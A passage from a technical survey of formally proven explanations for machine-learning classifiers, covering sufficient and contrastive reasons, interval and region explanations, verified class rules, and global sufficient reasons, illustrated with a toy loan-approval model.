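Changing one feature is often enough to reverse a decision, but guaranteeing that the decision stays the same requires holding many features fixed. For a neural network, a sufficient reason, meaning a set of features that guarantees the decision when fixed, tends to include most of the features in a dataset. The datasets have about 27 features on average.

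The networks are also tiny, with at most 1,121 trainable parameters. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) puts the practical limit at a few tens of ReLU units. *Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026) reports no observable improvement for neural networks since the first experiments in 2019 when the reason must hold over the whole feature space. It adds that the guarantee depends on the software being correct, and cites work that found bugs in publicly available formal explainers.

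### How the two kinds of reason determine each other

A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. The minimal sufficient reasons for an input are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its minimal contrastive reasons, and vice versa. This duality follows from Raymond Reiter's earlier work on diagnosing faults in systems.

For f at (1, 1, 1, 0), the minimal contrastive reasons are {x2} and {x1, x3}. A set that hits both must contain x2 and either x1 or x3, which gives the two minimal sufficient reasons, {x1, x2} and {x2, x3}. Conversely, a set that hits both sufficient reasons must contain either x2 or both x1 and x3, which gives the two contrastive reasons. The theorem holds because if a supposedly sufficient set missed a contrastive reason, all the features in that reason would be free to change, and changing them could alter the prediction.

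The duality also lets a program use the counterexamples from failed deletions. In the table of steps, the counterexample (1, 0, 1, 0) differs from the applicant only in x2, and (0, 1, 0, 0) differs only in x1 and x3. The sets {x2} and {x1, x3} are the two contrastive reasons, so the four solver calls already provide enough information to derive every minimal reason for this decision. In larger problems, a program can propose a set containing at least one feature from every contrastive reason found so far, then use the solver to check whether the set is sufficient. The solver returns either a proof that it is or a counterexample that reveals another contrastive reason.

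### What a proof about one applicant covers

The definition of a sufficient reason refers to one input, but its "for every x" covers the whole feature space. Once the solver has proved that job and income suffice for the applicant (1, 1, 1, 0), the same proof explains the approval of all four possible applicants with a job and a high income. Marques-Silva calls such explanations "localized" because the computation starts from one instance but the result holds globally. LIME, by contrast, doesn't specify where its description stops being valid.

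The applicant's two minimal sufficient reasons together cover six of the eight inputs that f approves. They miss people who have a guarantor but neither a job nor a high income, and they don't explain any refusals. So a proven local explanation is a correct part of a global one, but someone still has to find the other parts.

A contrastive reason generalizes much less to other inputs, because its definition requires only that one altered input change the decision. Losing a high income changes the decision for applicant (1, 1, 1, 0) but not for applicant (0, 1, 1, 0), who has the same income and guarantor but no job.

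Even a sufficient reason may apply to very few inputs. With yes/no features, a reason that fixes eight of them covers 1/256 of the feature space, and one that fixes fifteen covers 1/32,768. Some of those inputs may be impossible. The problem is worse with continuous features, because a reason such as "aged 56 and 180 cm tall" does not apply to a patient aged 57, even if the model would treat both patients identically.

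### Widening values into intervals

Kolárik and colleagues use a small neural network to show how much the values in an explanation can vary. The network has three features, each between 0 and 4, and two hidden units. Its arithmetic simplifies to predicting class c₁ exactly when 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 4x2. At the input (1, 1, 3), the values x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 form a minimal sufficient reason, because 6 + 15 = 21 and 4x2 can't exceed 16. Since the difference is 5, both values could vary somewhat without affecting the prediction.

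An inflated explanation gives each feature in a sufficient reason a range instead of a single value, and guarantees the same prediction for every combination of values in those ranges. In 2023, Izza and colleagues proposed widening one bound at a time by a small step and calling the solver after each step. Small steps require many calls, but a large step can overshoot the boundary and leave the range narrower than necessary. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* introduces Onestep, which replaces the steps with one optimisation problem per bound. The solver finds the nearest value at which the class could change, and the range stops just short of it.

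The order of the features matters here too. If Onestep widens x1 first in the small network, x1 can range from 1/6 to 4, but x3 can't be widened beyond 3 to 4. The box fills 24% of the feature space. If it widens x3 first, x3 ranges from 2 to 4 and x1 from 1 to 4, and the box fills 37.5%.

The paper's other method, Twostep, widens each range part of the way, then makes a second pass to use the remaining room. When the first pass goes halfway, the same two orders give boxes of 28% and 35%. Twostep's result depends less on the order than Onestep's, but Onestep can do better with a lucky order.

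The experiments used 12 datasets and neural networks with one hidden layer, which had as many units as there were features. Coverage is the average number of records in the dataset that fall inside an explanation's ranges, including the record being explained. The table shows seven of the datasets, with Twostep's first pass going a quarter of the way.

| Dataset | Features | Records | Covered by Onestep | Covered by Twostep | Time, Onestep / Twostep |
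|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood Transfusion | 4 | 748 | 149.6 | 157.8 | 0.14 s / 0.16 s |
| Banknote Authentication | 4 | 1,372 | 25.2 | 33.3 | 0.16 s / 0.20 s |
| Pima (diabetes) | 8 | 768 | 7.4 | 8.9 | 0.26 s / 0.38 s |
| Glass | 9 | 214 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.34 s / 0.52 s |
| Wine | 13 | 178 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.45 s / 0.71 s |
| Breast Cancer Wisconsin | 30 | 569 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.70 s / 3.02 s |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 351 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.94 s / 4.02 s |

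The paper's headline improvement of 72.60% comes from the Glass data, where it amounts to about one extra record. For all five datasets with 13 or more features, an explanation of a neural network usually covered only the record it explained. Explanations of simple models can cover many more records. For a linear classifier on the Blood Transfusion data, the average explanation covered about 520 of the 748 records.

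The paper compares Twostep only with Onestep, which stands in for the 2023 method, so the improvement over that method itself remains unmeasured. Twostep also does not always do better than Onestep. For a linear classifier on a dataset about students' knowledge, it covered fewer records in 89 cases and more in 60.

### Regions with other shapes

Intervals can only describe a box, but the boundary between two classes is often slanted or curved. Kolárik and colleagues therefore use space explanations. A space explanation of a class c is any formula φ about the features such that the model assigns c to every input that satisfies φ. Sufficient reasons and interval explanations are special cases in which φ has a restricted form.

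They find such formulas by Craig interpolation, a technique from logic. Let A be the statement "the input is v", and let B combine the network's formula, the allowed feature ranges and the claim that the class is not c. A and B contradict each other because the network assigns c to v. An interpolation algorithm uses the solver's proof of this contradiction to extract a formula I that follows from A, contradicts B and uses only the variables they share, which are the input features. I is true of v because it follows from A, and no allowed input that satisfies I can have another class because I contradicts B. The algorithm can then try to generalise I again.

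For the small network, x1 + x3 ≥ 4 is a valid space explanation. The whole feature space has a volume of 64, which makes it easy to compare how much of the space this explanation and the others cover.

| Explanation of class c₁ | Condition | Share of feature space |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 | 0% (a line) |
| Kolárik and colleagues' interval example | 1 ≤ x1 ≤ 4 and 3 ≤ x3 ≤ 4 | 19% |
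| Onestep, x3 first | 1 ≤ x1 ≤ 4 and 2 ≤ x3 ≤ 4 | 37.5% |
| Region | x1 + x3 ≥ 4 | 50% |
| The network's exact rule | 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 4x2 | 91% |

The region covers more than half of the inputs that belong to c₁, and it captures a trade-off between x1 and x3 that no box could. The search starts from the input (1, 1, 3), but the region's definition doesn't mention that input. A space explanation is therefore very close to a rule for a whole class.

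Readability is the main difficulty. Kolárik and colleagues call the interpolation algorithms "blind" because they give the user little control over the shape of the formula. A formula that combines many inequalities over dozens of features can be as hard to understand as the model. Kolárik and colleagues suggest plotting two features at a time, as they do with age and cholesterol for a model of heart-attack risk. The plot can show a slice through the region the formula describes, which is exact but holds every other feature fixed, or a projection, which can make the region look too large.

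They describe space explanations as much more general in practice than earlier kinds. This generality is hard to measure because two regions often overlap without either containing the other, computing volumes in high dimensions takes a lot of computation, and the volume is zero whenever a formula fixes a continuous feature to one value.

### Giving contrastive reasons a region

Ignatiev and colleagues extend contrastive reasons so that they also hold for more than one altered input. Their algorithm finds a minimal contrastive reason and an altered input that changes the prediction, then runs the deletion algorithm on that input, trying to remove only the unchanged features. The result specifies which features to change, which to keep, and which can take any value.

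For f at (1, 1, 1, 0), changing x2 gives (1, 0, 1, 0), and deletion leaves x1 and x2 fixed. The resulting explanation is "with a low income and a permanent job, f refuses, whether or not there is a guarantor". Starting from {x1, x3} gives the explanation that f refuses anyone with neither a job nor a guarantor, regardless of income. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that every minimal contrastive reason can be extended in this way.

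In the experiments on tree ensembles, 58.3% of the features were free on average, and 0.2% of the explanations covered only the altered input. For neural networks, the figures were 17.4% and 21.8%. Choosing an altered input further from the decision boundary improved them to 22.2% and 11.8%. The average time was 2.1 seconds for tree ensembles and 0.31 seconds for neural networks without this change.

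The method also compares well with generating a counterfactual first and adding a proof afterwards. DiCE, a popular counterfactual generator, produces a single altered input, and one can then compute a sufficient reason for it. The resulting regions were about as large, but for tree ensembles 22.6% of the reasons left out at least one of DiCE's changes, so the guarantee would not depend on something the applicant had been told to change.

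### Giving up reach for speed

A verifier's task gets harder as more features become free to vary, because it has to search a larger region. Huang and Marques-Silva reduce the region by adding a distance limit to the definition of a sufficient reason. The prediction has to hold only for inputs x that satisfy ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε, where v is the input being explained and ε is a chosen distance. They call the result a distance-restricted explanation.

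Their example is a classifier of three real numbers that returns 1 when 0 < x1 < 2 and 4x1 ≥ x2 + x3, and 0 otherwise. At the input (1, 1, 1), a sufficient reason over the whole feature space has to fix all three features. If the absolute changes to the input can total at most 1, fixing x1 is enough. The deletion algorithm and the duality still apply under this limit, with contrastive reasons restricted to the same distance.

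Each deletion step becomes a robustness query, which checks whether a small change to an input can alter the model's prediction. This is a practical advantage because many researchers have worked on fast verifiers for such queries. Huang and Marques-Silva show how to use any suitable verifier with at most one query per feature, and their preliminary experiments support the method's efficiency. SwiftXplain, a later algorithm, also checks groups of features in parallel.

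Suppose that at most one feature may change when explaining f at (1, 1, 1, 0). The contrastive reason {x1, x3} disappears because it needs two changes, and x2 alone becomes a sufficient reason. This reason is shorter than either unrestricted one, but the proof covers only four inputs. A reader who forgets the one-change limit will take the explanation to be "high income: approve", which is the same rule as the inaccurate surrogate h.

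Huang and Marques-Silva see distance-restricted explanations as a rigorous definition of what other researchers loosely call local explanations. That seems right, since the distance determines exactly where the explanation applies. But proving these explanations faster does not help produce a global one unless someone can also cover the rest of the feature space.

### One decision, many reasons

A single decision can have many minimal sufficient reasons. Suppose a lender checks 31 yes/no conditions and approves anyone who meets at least 16. For an applicant who meets all 31, any 16 conditions form a minimal sufficient reason, so there are 300,540,195 of them. The number grows exponentially if the lender adds conditions and keeps requiring a majority. The deletion algorithm returns one of these reasons, and which one depends only on the order of the features. Calling it "the reason" would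 be misleading, because the 15 conditions it leaves out matter just as much.

The proof is still correct, since the 16 conditions guarantee approval, but it doesn't show that a feature missing from the explanation is irrelevant. An applicant who receives only {x2, x3} from the first lender might conclude that their job made no difference, although it would secure the approval if they lost their guarantor.

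The duality offers a partial remedy that takes little computation. A feature belongs to every minimal sufficient reason exactly when it is a contrastive reason on its own. With yes/no features, an analyst can check this without a solver by flipping each feature in turn and running the classifier. At (1, 1, 1, 0), income is the only feature whose flip changes f's decision, so every sufficient reason must include it. Deciding whether a feature belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason is usually much harder. Marques-Silva reports that a specialised method for random forests does this orders of magnitude more efficiently than a direct encoding of the question.

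Another remedy is to combine the reasons into scores. Marques-Silva describes Shapley values based on sufficiency instead of average output, similar to measures of voting power. If a set of features has value 1 when it is sufficient and 0 otherwise, income gets 2/3 of the credit at (1, 1, 1, 0) under f, while job and guarantor get 1/6 each. Under g, the guarantor gets 2/3. These scores distinguish the two classifiers, but they no longer show which combinations guarantee the result.

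Listing every reason would avoid the arbitrary choice, but a complete list can be too long to read or even to compute. Ignatiev and colleagues had a related problem when they tried to list all the closest inputs with a different prediction for their tree ensembles. The program reached its five-minute limit in 428 of 3,755 cases, and one completed list had 17,697 entries. For the lender with 31 conditions, the rule for all applicants fits in a sentence, but a complete list of reasons for one approval would have 300 million entries.

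## Proven rules for a whole class

Each reason on such a list explains the decision for one applicant. A more general question is which combinations of feature values guarantee approval for anyone who has them. Marques-Silva calls this a global explanation problem, defined by only a classifier and a class.

### Class rules and counterexamples

In 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, answered the global question with two definitions. A partial assignment gives values to some features and leaves the rest open. A partial assignment E is a class rule for class c if

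∀x ∈ F: (x has every value in E) → f(x) = c,

and if dropping any value from E would destroy this guarantee. A counterexample to class c is a minimal partial assignment that forces the classifier to give some other class. The word usually means a single input that refutes a claim, but here it stands for all the inputs that match the assignment. With only two classes, the counterexamples to approval are simply the class rules for refusal.

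The two lenders' classifiers are small enough for complete lists.

| Classifier | Class rules for approval | Counterexamples to approval |
|---|---|---|
| f | job, high income (x1 = 1, x2 = 1) | job, low income (x1 = 1, x2 = 0) |
| f | no job, guarantor (x1 = 0, x3 = 1) | no job, no guarantor (x1 = 0, x3 = 0) |
| f | high income, guarantor (x2 = 1, x3 = 1) | low income, no guarantor (x2 = 0, x3 = 0) |
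| g | job, guarantor (x1 = 1, x3 = 1) | job, no guarantor (x1 = 1, x3 = 0) |
| g | no job, high income (x1 = 0, x2 = 1) | no job, low income (x1 = 0, x2 = 0) |
| g | high income, guarantor (x2 = 1, x3 = 1) | low income, no guarantor (x2 = 0, x3 = 0) |

For f, the rules "job, high income" and "no job, guarantor" each cover four of the sixteen possible applicants. No applicant matches both, so together they cover all eight approvals. The remaining rule, "high income, guarantor", covers no additional applicants, but it is useful when someone doesn't know whether the applicant has a job.

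Unlike averaged importance scores, the lists distinguish f from g. One rule for f is that it approves any applicant with a job and a high income, whereas g refuses such an applicant if they lack a guarantor.

### Why every rule contradicts every counterexample

Ignatiev and colleagues prove that every rule for a class conflicts with every counterexample to that class, meaning that the two assign different values to at least one feature. Without such a conflict, an input could match both, and the classifier would have to put it both in the class and outside it. The proof assumes only that the classifier gives one answer per input, so it applies to any model.

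A complete list of one kind therefore determines the other. Two of the counterexamples for f are "job, low income" and "no job, no guarantor". A rule must contain "no job" or "high income" to contradict the first, and "job" or "guarantor" to contradict the second. Of the four resulting combinations, "no job" with "job" is impossible, and the other three are exactly the class rules for f. This generalises the hitting-set duality between sufficient and contrastive reasons, with the extra condition that the chosen values must not contradict one another.

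Ignatiev and colleagues turn the duality into an algorithm that proposes the smallest set of values contradicting every counterexample found so far. A solver then checks whether the set forces the class. If the solver finds an input with a different class, the algorithm deletes unnecessary values from that input, and the remaining values form a new counterexample. For approval under f, a run could go as follows.

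| Proposed rule | Applicant whom f refuses anyway | Result |
|---|---|---|
| no conditions | (0, 0, 0, 0) | counterexample: low income, no guarantor |
| high income | (0, 1, 0, 0) | counterexample: no job, no guarantor |
| guarantor | (1, 0, 1, 0) | counterexample: job, low income |
| job, high income | none | class rule |
| no job, guarantor | none | class rule |
| high income, guarantor | none | class rule |

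No further proposal is possible, so the list is complete. Larger models are harder because both the solver's check and the search for the smallest proposal are NP-hard, and the number of rules and counterexamples can be exponential. One can instead compile the classifier into a decision diagram and read the rules off that, but the diagram can be exponentially large too.

### Reading individual decisions from the lists

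Given a complete list of the rules for a class, we can look up local explanations. As Marques-Silva notes, the minimal sufficient reasons for an input are the class rules that it matches. The applicant (1, 1, 1, 0), who has a job, a high income and a guarantor, matches "job, high income" and "high income, guarantor". The deletion algorithm and the duality gave the same two sufficient reasons for this applicant.

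The counterexample "job, low income" means that everyone who matches it is refused, while the contrastive reason {x2} means only that a change of income can reverse this one approval. To find the contrastive reasons, we compare the applicant with each counterexample and note where they differ. The applicant differs from "job, low income" in x2, from "no job, no guarantor" in x1 and x3, and from "low income, no guarantor" in x2 and x3. The contrastive reasons are the sets that contain none of the others, {x2} and {x1, x3}.

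The same comparison finds the nearest input that the model puts in another class. Researchers call that input an adversarial example when the change is tiny and the new answer is wrong. To find the nearest input, one picks the counterexample that needs the fewest changes and leaves all other features as they are. In this example, the change is losing the high income.

Conversely, collecting every minimal sufficient reason for every approved applicant yields every class rule for approval. Local explanations therefore combine into a global one if each is proven and none is missing, but the merging methods met neither condition.

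### The 2019 experiment

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the duality on neural networks that tell fives from sixes in black-and-white images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For one image of a five, they selected a patch of 20 pixels that looked decisive, kept the image's other pixels fixed, and computed every rule and counterexample for the patch. They found 20 rules, each a single black pixel that guarantees the answer "5", and one counterexample, in which all 20 pixels are white. Exactly one of the 1,048,576 ways to colour the patch therefore changes the network's answer from five to six. For an image of a six with a patch of 7 pixels, they found 7 rules, each a single white pixel, and one counterexample, in which all 7 pixels are black.

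These lists are complete and proven, and they show the duality clearly. But 764 of the 784 pixels in the MNIST image kept the values of one picture, so the rules describe only a thin slice of the feature space around that picture. They reveal little about what makes the network answer "5" in general. Ignatiev and colleagues used patches because there were so many explanations and counterexamples, which hints at the main difficulty with complete lists.

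### When a list of rules describes the whole model

A rule for a class can be correct but apply to almost no inputs. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) lists four properties of an ideal rule set: it is always correct, it determines the output for every input, it contains only a few short rules, and an efficient algorithm can find it.

A solver can test the first two properties. It tests correctness by searching for an input that matches a rule but gets a different class from the classifier, and coverage by searching for an input that matches no rule. If neither exists, the rules have 100% fidelity over the whole feature space, not just on a sample. Four rules pass both tests for f: "job, high income: approve", "job, low income: refuse", "no job, guarantor: approve" and "no job, no guarantor: refuse". The three approval rules alone would fail the coverage test, and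 they would also hold for a bank that approved everybody.

Wurm examines several kinds of rule for networks with ReLU units. Propositional rules restrict single features to ranges. Oblique rules limit weighted sums of features, such as "income minus twice the debt is above 10". M-of-N rules require at least, at most or exactly a set number of conditions to hold. Monotonicity rules state that a score cannot fall when certain features move in a given direction. For each kind, checking whether a network obeys a rule is coNP-complete.

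In the proof, a rule that fails has a short certificate of its failure, which lists which units are active and on which side of each of the rule's boundaries the input and output lie. Given this list, the network's arithmetic is linear, and a program can find an offending input in polynomial time. Finding the right list is the slow step. To show that the problem is hard, Wurm builds a network whose output reaches 1 exactly when a given logical formula has a solution. Checking the rule "the output stays below 1" therefore settles whether the formula has a solution.

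Wurm asks two more questions about sets of rules, without reference to a given network. A set is consistent if some network obeys all its rules, and exhaustive if the rules never leave more than one possible output for an input. Checking either property is coNP-hard for propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules. For monotonicity rules it is trivial. A network that always gives the same output obeys every such rule, whatever that output is, so a set of these rules is always consistent and never exhaustive. Proving that a higher income never hurts an applicant may be valuable, but no set of such rules fully describes a lender's model.

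Wurm proves that a finite set of propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules can fully determine a ReLU network's numerical outputs only if the network is constant. Any other network has a small box of inputs in which its output varies while each rule's condition is either true throughout or false throughout, so rearranging the outputs inside the box breaks no rule. This limit applies to numerical outputs, not to classes. A ReLU network is linear as long as the same units stay active, so finitely many oblique rules can describe its classes exactly, although the number of rules can grow exponentially with the number of units.

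### What happens when someone checks unproven rules

Checking rules is worthwhile because popular methods return some that have counterexamples. Ignatiev's *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* gives an example from a small dataset of animals. For a pit viper, Anchors produced the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins: reptile". The dataset also contains a toad that matches all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The solver's rule was "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs, a tail: reptile", and it holds for every possible input, including combinations of features that no real animal has.

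For five larger datasets, Ignatiev reports how often explanations of a boosted-tree model failed when a solver tested each explanation over the whole feature space.

| Dataset | Inputs explained | LIME | Anchors | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% | 70.7% |
| Lending | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% | 17.0% |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% | 85.9% |
| COMPAS | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% | 60.4% |
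| German | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% | 63.0% |

The test is somewhat unfair to all three methods, which are designed to describe the model near one input. LIME and SHAP aren't designed to return rules. A single exception anywhere also counts as a failure, even if the rule is right 99% of the time.

A further experiment, on neural networks with two-valued weights, answers part of this objection. It took rules with a precision of about 99% according to Anchors and used an approximate counting program to estimate how often they were right. Over the whole feature space, the averages were 67% for Adult, 75% for recidivism and 87% for lending. Within a neighbourhood of the input, where the rules are meant to apply, the averages rose to 81%, 80% and 92%, still well below 99%. The counting program guarantees only loose error bounds, though Ignatiev cites evidence that its actual errors are much smaller.

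### Prophecy: learn the rule, then try to prove it

Computing class rules from scratch is infeasible for most neural networks, but a program can guess rules from data so that a verifier only has to check them. Wurm knows of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, yet a tool from NASA and its partners has worked this way since 2019. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) describe its current version in *Prophecy*.

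Prophecy finds rules about the network's internal units. It runs the network on many inputs, records the values of the units in one layer, and trains a decision tree to predict the network's answer from them. Each path through the tree that ends in a single class becomes a candidate rule, such as "if unit 3 is active and unit 7 is inactive, the answer is 2". For each class, Prophecy selects the rule that the most training inputs satisfy and passes it to Marabou, a verifier for neural networks. For each other class, Marabou searches for an input that satisfies the rule but scores higher for that class than for the rule's class.

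In Gopinath and colleagues' MNIST example, Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. For a rule about the digit 2, it ruled out six of the nine other digits but ran out of time on the remaining three, after 20 minutes in total. Across both rules, it ruled out the other digit in 15 of 18 comparisons. Gopinath and colleagues don't report what share of all the rules Prophecy extracts can be proved, so these results don't show how often a proof succeeds.

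| Rule | Training images that satisfy it | Share of correctly classified test images of the digit | Precision on test images | Outcome of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 5 | 4,332 | 78.18% | 100% | complete |
| Digit 2 | 917 | 18.44% | 94.66% | six of nine digits |

The successful proof is less impressive than it seems. The digit-5 rule covers a layer of ten units, requiring the unit for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and the units for eight other digits to be at most 1,778.3. This appears to be the output layer, where each unit holds the score for one digit. If so, the limits alone guarantee that 5 outscores those eight digits, and only the digit 9, whose score may go up to 2,664, needs further work. The rule then means little more than "the network answers 5 when its score for 5 is high and the others are low". The digit-2 rule uses an earlier layer of 32 units, so it could reveal more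 about how the network works, but its proof remained incomplete.

Prophecy's proofs also don't cover every input, although its rules are supposed to hold for all of them. Marabou searches only a box in which each pixel stays between the lowest and highest values it takes in the supporting training images, and the units in the chosen layer stay within similar bounds. An unusual image outside the box could satisfy the rule and get a different answer. If the proof fails, Prophecy tries again with the layer's values fixed at those of a single training image. Everything after that layer depends only on those values, so fixing them also fixes the answer. The retry therefore always succeeds in principle, but it proves almost nothing beyond the network's answer for that one image.

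Prophecy can explain a rule in terms of the input by running a deletion algorithm on the pixels of an image that satisfies the rule. This produces a sufficient reason for that one image, which is a local explanation, not a rule for the whole class. The rules about internal units have other uses that don't require anyone to interpret them. For example, they can split a difficult proof about a network into two easier ones, the first from the input to the chosen layer and the second from there to the output.

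Gopinath and colleagues also applied Prophecy to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, but tested these rules only on data. The rule for predicting that CLIP classifies an image correctly was right for about 67% of the test images that satisfied it. The reported percentages imply a test set with 100 correctly classified images and 49 misclassified ones, so predicting "correct" for every image would also have been right 67% of the time. The rule therefore seems to capture nothing that carries over to new images, although Gopinath and colleagues think the results show potential.

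### NeuroLogic: rules for a transformer, without proof

Other researchers have given up proof so they can work with larger models. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from DistilBERT, a language model with about 66 million parameters, trained here to label tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. DistilBERT is a transformer, like modern language models, but it is tiny by current standards.

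For each unit in a layer and each emotion, NeuroLogic finds the threshold that best separates tweets with that emotion from the rest. It keeps the 15 best units per emotion, records which of them exceed their thresholds for each tweet, and uses a decision tree to condense these patterns into a shorter list of rules. The 240 rules built from first-layer units label 38.92% of test tweets correctly. The 114 rules built from the sixth and last layer, with around four to six conditions each, label 80.58% correctly, compared with 80.59% for DistilBERT itself.

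The two accuracies are nearly identical, but that doesn't show that the rules and the model agree. Each is wrong about roughly 19% of the tweets, so they would disagree on nearly 39% if they were wrong about different tweets. Geng and colleagues write their rules with the logical symbol for "every input", but the rules come from a sample and are unproven.

The conditions also need translating into words. NeuroLogic does this by masking a word in a tweet and checking whether a condition stops being true. In the last layer, the strongest rule for sadness depends mostly on words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression", whereas in the first layer it depends largely on common words like "the" and "of". When used to identify sad tweets, the extracted words reach an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for a standard emotion dictionary.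 That is a clear improvement, but the score suggests that translating the internal rules into words loses much of what they capture.

### Rules that match a network exactly

A third approach restricts the network so that exact rules must exist. It comes from work on knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts such as "Ann works for Bell" and "Bell is in Leeds". A graph neural network can predict missing facts by passing numbers between connected items. Rules written in the language Datalog can also predict missing facts, for example "if x works for y and y is in z, then x works in z". The letters can stand for any items, so one short rule applies to graphs of every size.

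For Datalog rules, correctness is called soundness and coverage is called completeness. The rules are sound for a network if, on any input graph, the network predicts every fact they derive, and complete if they derive every fact the network predicts. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs*, introduced monotonic graph neural networks, proved that each one is equivalent to a set of Datalog rules, and showed how to extract the rules automatically.

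The researchers restrict the architecture so that adding facts can never lower a score, partly by excluding negative weights. Some such restriction is unavoidable because basic Datalog has no "not", so adding facts to a graph never removes a conclusion. A network whose prediction disappears when a fact is added can't match any set of such rules. For example, the lender's classifier f approves an applicant with a guarantor, no job and a low income, but refuses the same applicant after they find a job. If "has a job" is a fact that may or may not be in the graph, no basic Datalog program reproduces f.

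Ordinary graph networks don't seem to acquire this property by themselves. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) trained a popular type of graph network on standard tasks and verified that no Datalog rule was sound for the resulting models, even though the models were often highly accurate. A rule can fit every graph in a benchmark and still fail on another graph where extra facts lower the score. When the researchers changed the training to encourage sound rules, they found a trade-off between accuracy and the number of sound rules learned. Designers can therefore get exact rules, but they have to plan for them before training and may have to accept a less accurate model.

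### Do complete rule sets get too long to read?

The obvious objection to complete rule sets is their length, and the reported sizes don't refute it. The table includes two earlier rule extractors, ECLAIRE and CGXplain, which Geng and colleagues compare with NeuroLogic on MAGIC, a ten-feature dataset of telescope signals.

| Rules | Size | Proven and complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and colleagues, image of a 5, 20 free pixels | 20 rules, 1 counterexample | yes, for the patch |
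| Ignatiev and colleagues, image of a 6, 7 free pixels | 7 rules, 1 counterexample | yes, for the patch |
| ECLAIRE on MAGIC | 392 rules on average, 87.4% fidelity | no |
| CGXplain on MAGIC | 7.4 rules on average, 91.5% fidelity | no |
| NeuroLogic on MAGIC | 6 rules, 90.8% fidelity | no |
| NeuroLogic on tweets, last layer | 114 rules | no |

None of these results is a short, complete and proven list for a neural network over its whole feature space. The complete lists are short because almost every pixel was fixed, and the lists for whole models are short because some errors are allowed. NeuroLogic's list for MAGIC, for example, is wrong on about one input in eleven.

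Some models cannot be described by a short list of class rules. For the lender who requires any 16 of 31 conditions, all 300 million class rules for approval are needed, because each is the only rule that covers the applicant who meets exactly its 16 conditions. Yet a single M-of-N rule describes the whole policy, and by Wurm's results, allowing M-of-N rules does not move the checking problem to a harder complexity class. A richer rule language shortens the list only if it fits the model's logic, and there is no guarantee that it will fit a trained network's.

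An analyst can also stop before the list is complete. Each class rule is true on its own, so an incomplete list is still correct. A solver can find an input in the class that the listed rules miss. A random sample is enough to estimate the rules' coverage, since an error in the estimate would not make any rule false.

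## Features that settle every prediction

When a complete list of rules is too long to read, an analyst can instead name only the features the classifier needs. Bassan and colleagues (2024) study such explanations and compare how hard it is to answer the same questions about a single prediction and about the whole model.

### One set of features for every input

A set S of features is a global sufficient reason for f if

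∀x, z ∈ F: (xᵢ = zᵢ for every i in S) → f(x) = f(z).

A set of features S is a global sufficient reason if any two inputs with the same values on S get the same class. It has to determine the decision for every applicant, whereas a local sufficient reason has to do so for only one. The set of all features always qualifies, so the interesting question is how many of them one can drop.

The deletion algorithm answers this after a small change. Instead of comparing other inputs with one particular applicant, the solver looks for any two inputs that agree on the remaining features but get different classes. For the lender's classifier f, the results are:

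| Feature removed | Two applicants who agree on the other features | Decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 (job) | (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) | approve, refuse | restore x1 |
| x2 (income) | (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0) | approve, refuse | restore x2 |
| x3 (guarantor) | (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0) | approve, refuse | restore x3 |
| x4 (online) | every such pair | the same | leave out x4 |

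The global sufficient reason is {x1, x2, x3}, a set of features without values that covers all sixteen possible applicants. A class rule such as "job, high income: approve" specifies values and covers only the applicants who match them. The terms are easy to confuse because Marques-Silva calls a class rule a "global abductive explanation", while *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* uses "global sufficient reason" for any formula that forces one class.

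### The link to local explanations

A global sufficient reason must contain at least one feature from every contrastive reason of every input. If a set S shared no feature with some input's contrastive reason, changing the features in that reason could change the class while S stayed fixed, so S would not be sufficient for that input. Conversely, any set that contains a feature from every contrastive reason is a global sufficient reason. The same hitting-set relation holds for a single decision, but there the collection includes only that input's contrastive reasons.

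A global contrastive reason is a set of features that can be changed to alter the prediction for any input. Bassan and colleagues also prove the mirror-image result, that such a set must contain a feature from every local sufficient reason. For f, any two of the job, the income and the guarantor form a global contrastive reason. For example, changing only the income and the guarantor can reverse any decision the lender makes.

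These results show that an analyst can build the global set from local explanations, provided the collection of contrastive reasons is complete. The global set is also a correct sufficient reason for each applicant, although it may contain more features than necessary. For example, the approval of (1, 1, 1, 0) needs only two features, either job and income or income and guarantor.

### Why there is only one minimal set

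A single decision can have hundreds of millions of minimal sufficient reasons, as with the lender who requires any 16 of 31 conditions. But Bassan and colleagues prove that the whole model has exactly one subset-minimal global sufficient reason.

The main step is to show that if two sets A and B are both global sufficient reasons, so is their intersection. Suppose two applicants, p and q, agree on every feature that A and B share, and a third applicant, r, has p's values on the features in A and q's values on all the others. Since r agrees with p on A, they get the same class. But r also agrees with q on B, because p and q have the same values on the shared features and r has q's values on the rest of B. So r and q get the same class too, which means p and q do as well. The shared features are therefore enough to determine the class. If A and B were different minimal sets, their intersection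 would be a smaller sufficient set, contradicting their minimality.

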